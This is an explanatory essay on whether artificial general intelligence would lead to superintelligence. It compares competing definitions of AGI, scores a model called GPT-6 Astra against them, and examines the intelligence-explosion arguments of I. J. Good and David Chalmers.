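# Does artificial general intelligence lead to superintelligence?

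## What the terms mean and what it would be for one to follow from the other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. Many researchers and company heads expect ASI to come after AGI, and some treat the step as more or less automatic. But researchers disagree about where either threshold lies, which makes this expectation hard to state precisely and even harder to test.

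The meaning of AGI became a practical question on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sold OpenAI the chips for Astra's training, posted "AGI has arrived" on X without qualification, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The AGI Society, a research association that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. The Next Web does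 credit Brockman with a definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase doesn't specify which humans, what they are compared on, or how to test the claim.

An operational definition would close those gaps, because it gives a procedure anyone can use to check whether the term applies. The standard example is from Alan Turing, who thought in 1950 that "intelligent" was too vague to argue about and proposed calling a machine intelligent if a person cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Brockman told this story, and praised Turing's approach, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. Later in the interview he called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*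 (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it.

Huang had been more precise in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI was already here, as Fortune (2026) reported. This test may measure luck and marketing as much as intelligence, but one could at least check it in principle. No test for AGI is generally accepted. The AGI Society lists a long series of proposals going back to Turing, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that ASI has no agreed technical threshold either.

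In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only equaled human experts on every task would fall between the two terms.

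These descriptions are based on a mathematical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. On this scale, intelligence is a continuum with no natural break at the human level. The score is precisely defined but cannot be calculated in practice, because nobody can run an agent through infinitely many tasks, and the weights depend on the length of the shortest program that describes each task, which no general procedure can compute. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score as a conceptual guide rather than to measure intelligence.

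### Generality and level

Much of the confusion comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can do (its generality) with how well it does them (its level). Musser gives two examples in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level at arithmetic but no generality, since it is useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that produce text, were general because they would attempt a translation, a recipe or a legal argument, but their level was low and they could barely write a coherent paragraph. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived years ago, with language. That position is consistent if AGI requires only generality, but most people who use the term also require a certain level.

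The same two dimensions, level of performance and generality, explain a disagreement that followed a mathematical announcement on November 20, 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function and had been open since the 19th century. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there was still no car that drives itself under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was impressed by the level of performance and LeCun was complaining about a lack of generality, so they could both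 be right about their facts. If ASI means exceeding humans across virtually all domains, one proof cannot establish it. But Claude also writes software and answers medical questions, and a general system that performs this well in one field is better evidence for ASI than a specialized program would be.

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He and his colleagues always expected machines to go past it, since they saw no reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. Current models are also uneven and already beat people at many things, so by the time one of them reaches the median human on its weaker tasks, it will be far above the median on its stronger ones. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks for this reason. If the human level is arbitrary, that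 removes one reason to expect progress to stop there, but it leaves open what would drive further progress and how fast it would be.

### Four things "follows" can mean

Someone who says that ASI follows from AGI may be making any of these claims:

1. ASI follows by definition, because anything that deserves the name AGI is already superintelligent.
2. ASI is possible in principle once there is AGI.
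3. ASI is likely after AGI, if development continues.
4. ASI is inevitable after AGI, whatever anyone decides.

They need different evidence, and it is easy to argue for one of them and come away believing another.

Whether AGI brings ASI by definition depends on which definitions are used. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now say "AGI" when they mean ASI. In that usage, "AGI brings ASI" is true by definition, not because of any fact about the world. Under the DeepMind group's definitions it is false, since a system at the median human level is an AGI but falls far short of ASI. Defining a system also doesn't make it possible to build. AIXI, a mathematical agent, by definition earns the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but no computer can run it because its choices are incomputable. Real machines can only approximate it.

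The case for possibility in principle is much stronger. A digital system can be copied together with its memories and run faster on better hardware, and thousands of copies can share what each has learned. None of that works with people, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one considers whole collectives of AI systems. But how likely ASI is within a given period depends on the rate of progress. The same group estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, has been growing about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, growing investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, for a product of 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years of that growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. This would produce only slow, steady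 progress if each further gain in ability requires exponentially more effective compute, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. AI that helps to build better AI might speed this up further, in the extreme case leading to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these will happen, and they allow that the present approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. ASI would remain possible in principle in all these cases.

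Even if continued development would probably produce ASI, ASI isn't inevitable, because people control whether development continues. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A growth curve is evidence about what happens while people keep building, so one can believe that continued scaling would produce ASI and also believe that companies or governments will stop before reaching it.

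### How developers make current models

Whether ASI is likely "if development continues" also depends on the kind of development, so it helps to know how current systems are built. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Musser explains that the network has to learn grammar and facts, along with much else about the world, without being given them directly, because it cannot predict well otherwise.

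The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that has to pass certain checks. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more probable. Brockman also traces this idea to Turing, who imagined a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pretraining text is mostly a record of what people have already thought and written. Reinforcement learning matters for the question of superintelligence because a grader can reward a proof or strategy that no person ever wrote down, provided there is a reliable way to tell that it is good.

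Developers can improve a model's performance after training without changing its weights. They can give it more test-time compute, which is the computing power it uses while working on a problem. With more compute, the model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose among them. Developers can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory, or a loop in which to plan and act.

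Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scaffolding can matter. This benchmark puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, which wipes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that let it keep that reasoning from one move to the next. The weights were the same both times. Astra therefore has no single level on this test until someone specifies the scaffolding, which is awkward for any definition of AGI that relies on a score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI. Scaffolding can also hurt performance. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of the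 written instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly prepared for earlier models, which he compared to training wheels, now make Astra perform worse.

### Scaling, additions and new designs

Scaling, in the strict sense, means using more computing power, more data or a larger model without changing the basic design. Astra appears to be an example, since it came from OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 specialized chips (GPUs). But outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement came from scaling, because Brockman would not discuss its architecture.

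An addition keeps the basic design and attaches something to it, such as a memory or a set of tools. Brockman's favorite example is a scratchpad in which a model writes notes to itself. With one, a model that takes in shorter texts at once gets surprisingly far. Two years earlier, he said, people in the field would have told you that a model needs to take in extremely long texts at once to remember what it is doing. Many copies of a model working as a team would also be an addition, though Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, counts better coordination among agents as a separate pathway to ASI.

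A new design changes how the system learns or represents the world. LeCun holds that large language models will never be enough for general intelligence. He wants "world models", which would learn how their surroundings work, anticipate the consequences of their own actions and plan, as Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* summarizes his view. Brockman disagreed in the spring of 2026, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, calling the debate about how far text models can go settled: "it is going to go to AGI." His claim is only about AGI, so one could accept it and still think that ASI needs a new design.

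In practice the borders are unclear, which affects how to read the trends. Brockman told Stratechery that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance but like a series of paradigm shifts up close. The same is true of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which includes a factor of 3 from better algorithms that comes largely from many small inventions. A long, steady trend is therefore weak evidence that more hardware alone would have produced it, and anyone who extends the curve is assuming that people will keep making these inventions at the same rate.

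Evidence on whether ASI follows from AGI comes from analysis of definitions, philosophical arguments, growth models and the measurements behind them, records of scaling, experiments on AI systems, and surveys of experts. Definitions and philosophical arguments mostly help show what is true by definition or possible in principle. The other kinds of evidence mostly help estimate how likely ASI is and whether it would require a different design.

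## How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of AGI, and some tie it to superintelligence much more closely than others. The two features of a definition that matter most are whether its scale continues above the human level and whether a system must be able to do AI research to qualify. A scale that stops at the human level cannot measure superintelligence. Many people expect superintelligence to follow AGI because an AGI would design better AI, but this argument is incomplete if a system can qualify as an AGI without being good at designing AI.

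### Scales that continue past the human level

The Legg-Hutter score is the most abstract of the well-known accounts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything it has observed so far.
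- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a task together with the rewards it pays out.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some fixed reference computer.
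- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, the environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

The formula has no term for humans, and its scale continues past them up to AIXI. That leaves room for ASI, but the formula doesn't measure how hard ASI would be to reach. An agent could also score high overall and still fail at AI research, because E contains infinitely many tasks besides versions of that one.

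Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weights favor simple environments, but these can still be hard, like Go, whose rules fit into a short program. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. This objection matters because the weights determine which of two agents is more intelligent when each does better in some environments. The choice of reference computer can also change the ranking, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a test from the measure is not straightforward, because more computation brings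 an estimate closer to the true score but never completes the calculation.

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grades performance in five steps (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) tied to percentiles of human performance. It grades generality separately and treats autonomy as a third dimension. The framework put the leading language models of its time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest step, as Aguilera Briones (2026) recounts in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate it with "Competent AGI". By that definition, expert, virtuoso and superhuman systems rank above AGI, though the scale is not evidence that anyone can build them.

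A competent AGI needn't be able to do AI research, because the requirement covers most cognitive tasks and AI research could be one of the exceptions. It is hard to be more definite because Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would look like but did not assemble one. They also left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find this puzzling. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which seems to them no harder to check than many mental skills. If only cognitive tasks count, a system could also qualify as an ASI without being able to make coffee.

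François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do tasks it was not prepared for. By this measure, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is more intelligent than a machine that needs a thousand times as much practice to drive equally well. Efficiency has no natural ceiling at the human level. ARC scores stop at 100 percent, but systems can also be compared by how many actions they need. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra took about half as many actions per level as the human solvers, Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

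A system that learned everything new faster than people do could presumably learn AI research too, so Chollet's account links AGI to ASI more closely than the other two do. But none of the ARC puzzles involves AI research, so the link depends on whether efficiency at puzzles carries over to research. According to Aguilera Briones, some worry that ARC measures a knack for one class of abstract puzzle, while its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for humans, so a system that fails them must be missing something real. That reply is reasonable when systems fail but less helpful once they succeed, because a system could solve easy, varied puzzles and still fail at hard research.

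### Scales that end at a human standard

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. According to the paper, the makers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests revised them along the lines of this theory in the late 1990s and 2000s. They use the theory to define ten domains worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A system with 100 points is an AGI.

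OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and its successor GPT-5 scored 57. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* breaks the scores down by domain. GPT-5 has ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for on-the-spot reasoning (where GPT-4 had zero), four for vision and none for long-term memory storage. These scores are out of date by now, but they show that the scale doesn't measure ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, and a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points.

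This account therefore cannot be used to distinguish an AGI from an ASI. A system with 100 points might be moderately good at many things or better than every living expert in every field. It also need not be able to do AI research, since few well-educated adults can. Aguilera Briones also questions whether the tests, which psychologists validated on people, measure the same abilities when adapted for machines.

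OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into requirements for breadth and autonomy, so a system that does excellent work but needs someone to direct every action would fail. Jensen Huang's test is also economic, since it asks whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. So is the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. That fraction can't exceed 100 percent, so it doesn't measure how much better than people the machines are.

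The Charter's definition requires AGI to "outperform" people, so this AGI would be partway to ASI by definition, already better than people at more than half of paid work. AI research is economically valuable, but it is such a small part of the economy that a system could be unable to do it and still qualify as AGI. In practice, a system that was better than people at most skilled office work would probably be useful in an AI laboratory. The definition's weakness is that it mixes ability with economics. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheaper, without matching what the worker can do, and Aguilera Briones points out that a machine can also match people in areas where nobody pays for the work.

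### AGI without a threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and had immediate effects. They expect no particular level of AI capability to mark such a break, and they expect AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. The adoption of electricity took decades. On their view, people could therefore identify a system as AGI only in retrospect.

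Narayanan and Kapoor would measure AI's impact on society, which gives them no scale of intelligence that could continue above the human level. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. However, they don't predict that progress will stop. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it.

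Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously but want to test for it directly. Most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on these. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues also expect human institutions to limit the pace of change even where AI is very capable. If AI finds new drugs faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms drug testing.

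Whether AI can produce much better AI is a separate question from whether much better AI would transform society quickly, though people often treat them as one when they discuss AGI. Someone could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues say about institutions and still expect ASI, while thinking that hospitals and courts would take decades to make full use of it.

| Account | What it measures | Does the scale continue above the human level? | Must an AGI be able to do AI research? | What it implies about ASI |
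|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Yes, up to AIXI | There is no threshold for AGI, so no | ASI has a place on the scale, at an unknown distance |
| *Levels of AGI* | Human percentile, with generality and autonomy graded separately | Yes, with three steps above "competent" | No | ASI is a further achievement and not part of AGI |
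| Chollet's measure | Efficiency at acquiring skill on unfamiliar tasks | Yes, though ARC percentages stop at 100 | No, but a very efficient learner could presumably learn it | A fairly close link, if efficiency at puzzles carries over to research |
| Ten-domain score | Match with a well-educated adult in ten domains | No | No | Nothing, since an AGI and an ASI get the same score |
| OpenAI's Charter | Better performance than people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | In part: AGI must beat people, but by no stated margin | Not strictly | An AGI is partway to ASI by definition |
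| Narayanan and Kapoor | Impact on society, in retrospect | There is no scale of intelligence | They treat this as a separate question and test it directly | The label "AGI" predicts nothing about ASI |

None of the six definitions requires AGI to be able to do AI research, so anyone who argues that AGI will build ASI has to give separate evidence for that ability. The table also contains no speeds. Choosing a definition can't settle whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research problems get harder, because that is an empirical question.

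### GPT-6 Astra under the six accounts

A week after OpenAI released Astra, the AGI Society assessed the model against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and found the evidence patchy. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design, the Society had results only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI had achieved. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalized and verified it.

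Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score, so it can't be used to judge Astra. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the design and training procedure behind a model like Astra, not with the finished model. The practical test closest to the Legg-Hutter score on the AGI Society's list is the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which tests an agent in automatically generated interactive environments. The tester can stop at any time, and a longer run gives a better estimate.

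Astra's place among the *Levels of AGI* depends on the tasks considered. It scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems far too hard for the median adult, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Neither score is a human percentile, so assigning a level would require testing people on the same tasks. Even then, it would be a matter of judgment whether these and similar benchmarks cover "most cognitive tasks".

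Chollet's account is the most favorable to Astra, which learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the benchmark covers: exploring an environment, modeling how it works, setting goals, and planning how to reach them. All four are plausible parts of intelligence, and a researcher needs them. But the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

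A ten-domain score for Astra would depend heavily on long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. The adapter that let Astra keep its reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3 gave it something closer to working memory than to the long-term memory needed to recall what a colleague explained last month. According to ZDNet Korea, Hendrycks and colleagues warned about similar substitutes, saying that developers make up for weak memory with very long inputs and search tools, which make a system look more capable than it is. How a system remembers may not matter for a task that takes an afternoon, as long as the work gets done, but that argument is less convincing for a research project that takes a year.

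Judging Astra by OpenAI's definition requires evidence about jobs, but the published results cover tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks. These figures show that Astra is better and faster than its predecessor, but they do not show whether it outperforms people who do such work for a living, or how often one of them would have to check its results. Narayanan and Kapoor would not use benchmarks to settle the matter. They think a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act, and they would wait to see what Astra changes once businesses have adopted it.

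Standards vary even more outside these six accounts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The consultancy Forrester thinks some of Marcus's criteria look more like superintelligence, and titled its own assessment *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Yet Forrester's "competent AGI" only has to work effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision. Such a system would fail the Charter's demand for autonomy and might not be general enough for DeepMind's "Competent AGI". Much of the progress toward ASI would therefore come before AGI by Marcus and Brundage's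 standard, but nearly all of it would come after AGI by Forrester's.

### One arrival claim and several verdicts

Aguilera Briones carried out a more formal version of this exercise on an earlier generation of models. It examined the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from public debate between 2023 and 2025, rather than taking it from any particular person, to expose its assumptions.

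Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of human labor, position on a scale such as *Levels of AGI*, a psychometric profile, or efficiency in acquiring skills. A sixth position sets no threshold. Aguilera Briones rates each of the five families low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent judges could agree on a test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies whom the system must match, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict and who may change the rules.

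The system could qualify as AGI only under the task-performance family of definitions, and only for someone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic family, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. *Levels of AGI* rated the system "Emerging". It did not qualify as AGI under the psychometric and skill-acquisition families, and there was no answer under the sixth position. The task-performance family also had the worst ratings, with "partial" for agreement among judges and "low" for everything else. Such a definition is easy to satisfy because the person making the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the system is good at.

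The claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, both use the phrase "well-educated adult". But the claim requires a system to beat that adult on many tasks, while the definition requires it to match the adult in all ten domains. In 2025, GPT-5 could meet the first requirement but was 43 points short of the second.

All these verdicts depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025, as Aguilera Briones says. The skill-acquisition verdict relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 percent of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026 Astra had nearly saturated the next version of the benchmark, so that verdict no longer describes the best systems. Another weakness is that one person selected the definitions, devised the criteria and assigned the ratings, and no independent raters have repeated the exercise. Aguilera Briones regrouped the definitions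 and found the same split, but acknowledges that this is not an independent check. Still, the main result doesn't depend on the exact ratings or the age of the evidence. The same systems passed under one definition and failed under others, and no further test would have removed the disagreement.

Someone who claims that AGI has arrived could object that the strict definitions set the wrong requirements, because a system that can handle most of an educated adult's job should not also have to store memories the way that adult does. Aguilera Briones grants that this objection has merit, but classifies it as an argument for choosing one definition over another and not as evidence that AGI has arrived. For the question of superintelligence, a better way to choose is to look for the abilities that progress to ASI would require. Long-term memory is plausibly among them, since a system that cannot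 retain what it learned from one experiment to the next would make a poor researcher, however well it answers questions.

### Does a vague threshold matter?

Some critics think the lack of a definition makes claims about AGI impossible to assess. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that vague concepts lead to claims that no result could refute, and that the familiar term makes people believe they agree on a goal when they don't. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that more data won't resolve the disagreement because intelligence is partly an evaluative concept, like health. People who value different abilities will disagree about which systems count as AGI, even if they agree about what every system can do.

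Suppose someone predicts that ASI will arrive within three years of AGI. If AGI came years ago with language models, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues, the prediction has already failed. If the count starts from Astra, the prediction remains open until September 2029. If AGI requires 100 points in the ten-domain score, the three years may not have begun. The person who made the prediction can always move to a later starting point, so no outcome would refute it.

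Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, take the opposite view. They argue that on a continuum of intelligence, nobody needs to fix the exact score at which AGI begins, as long as ASI is far enough above it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a similar point by comparing progress towards AGI with driving towards the Bay Area. The region has no sharp edge, but drivers can tell they are getting closer to it.

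Some comparisons of intelligence do not depend on how one weights its domains. If one system is at least as good as another in every domain and better in some, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. This was true of GPT-5 and GPT-4 in all the domains for which ZDNet Korea gives both scores, so one can say that OpenAI's models had improved without defining intelligence. Whether GPT-5 matched people does depend on the weights. It scored 57 points with equal weights, but if only mathematics and reading and writing had counted, it would have scored 100 and been an AGI in 2025. An ASI would be better than people in virtually every domain, so almost any choice of weights would put it above them. Because the scale is much clearer at ASI than around AGI, one can argue about whether ASI is possible, or whether progress is heading towards it, without agreeing on where AGI begins.

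Irving's comparison with driving to the Bay Area is less helpful for assessing the claim that ASI will follow from AGI. A driver has a map that shows the whole route, while AI researchers have the Legg-Hutter score, which nobody can calculate, and benchmarks on which the same system can be far ahead of people in some cases and far behind in others. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress on real tasks may be just as uneven, even if the underlying measure is smooth. The dispute is also about what happens after AGI, and gradual progress toward AGI doesn't show that progress will continue beyond it.

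The human level is not fixed either. People with better tools and education can do more, and Genewein and colleagues note that in the extreme case humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the work. They avoid this problem by comparing ASI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed reference like this, two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it exceeds humans, because one of them is picturing humans who can use the system.

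Vagueness about what "AGI" means is most harmful in arguments about causes. If the reason to expect ASI is that AGI will take over AI research, it matters a great deal whether "AGI" refers to a system that can do AI research or one that matches an educated adult on a test battery. Someone could establish that AGI has arrived in the second sense and then draw a conclusion that only follows from the first. Writers can avoid this by naming the ability at that point in the argument, for example "AI that can do open-ended AI research at least as well as the people who now do it". Researchers can test for that ability directly without first agreeing on what AGI means, as Kapoor and colleagues have started to do.

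## The philosophical arguments from human-level to superhuman AI

The best-known argument that AI will far surpass human intelligence, and one of the oldest, comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

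Good's argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person. Such a machine is already an ASI, or close to one, so the argument is about what an ASI could do next. It doesn't show that a machine at the level of the median human, who cannot design AI at all, would ever become so intelligent.

Good did address the earlier step, from a machine with human intelligence to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no reason for this, and although twice the money might buy a second machine or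 a faster one, two people of ordinary intelligence do not together have the abilities of a genius.

An earlier version of the argument fits AGI better. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good started from a machine that is merely "good enough" for people to have it design a better one. In this version, what matters is the ability to design a better machine, but it leaves open whether an AGI would have that ability.

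### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to cover the whole distance from human-level AI to superintelligence, and most later critics discuss his version. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His AI is therefore roughly an AGI, and his AI++ is an ASI. The argument has three premises:

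1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each claim is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice.

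Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Anyone asking what comes after AGI can grant this premise.

To argue for the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because making the copy more accurate only makes it more like the original brain. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks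 people will reach AI by an extendible method, or by one that soon leads to an extendible method, and that extending that method will produce AI+.

The last part doesn't quite follow immediately from the definition, although Chalmers says it does. An easy improvement to an average human-level system makes it slightly better than average, but an AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so the method must stay extendible over the whole range between them. Experience since 2010 partly supports Chalmers. Developers have kept extending one broad method, training neural networks, and in mathematics their models passed the average person without slowing down at that level. This is good evidence that the human average is no barrier in fields where a grader can check the answers, but weaker evidence about other fields.

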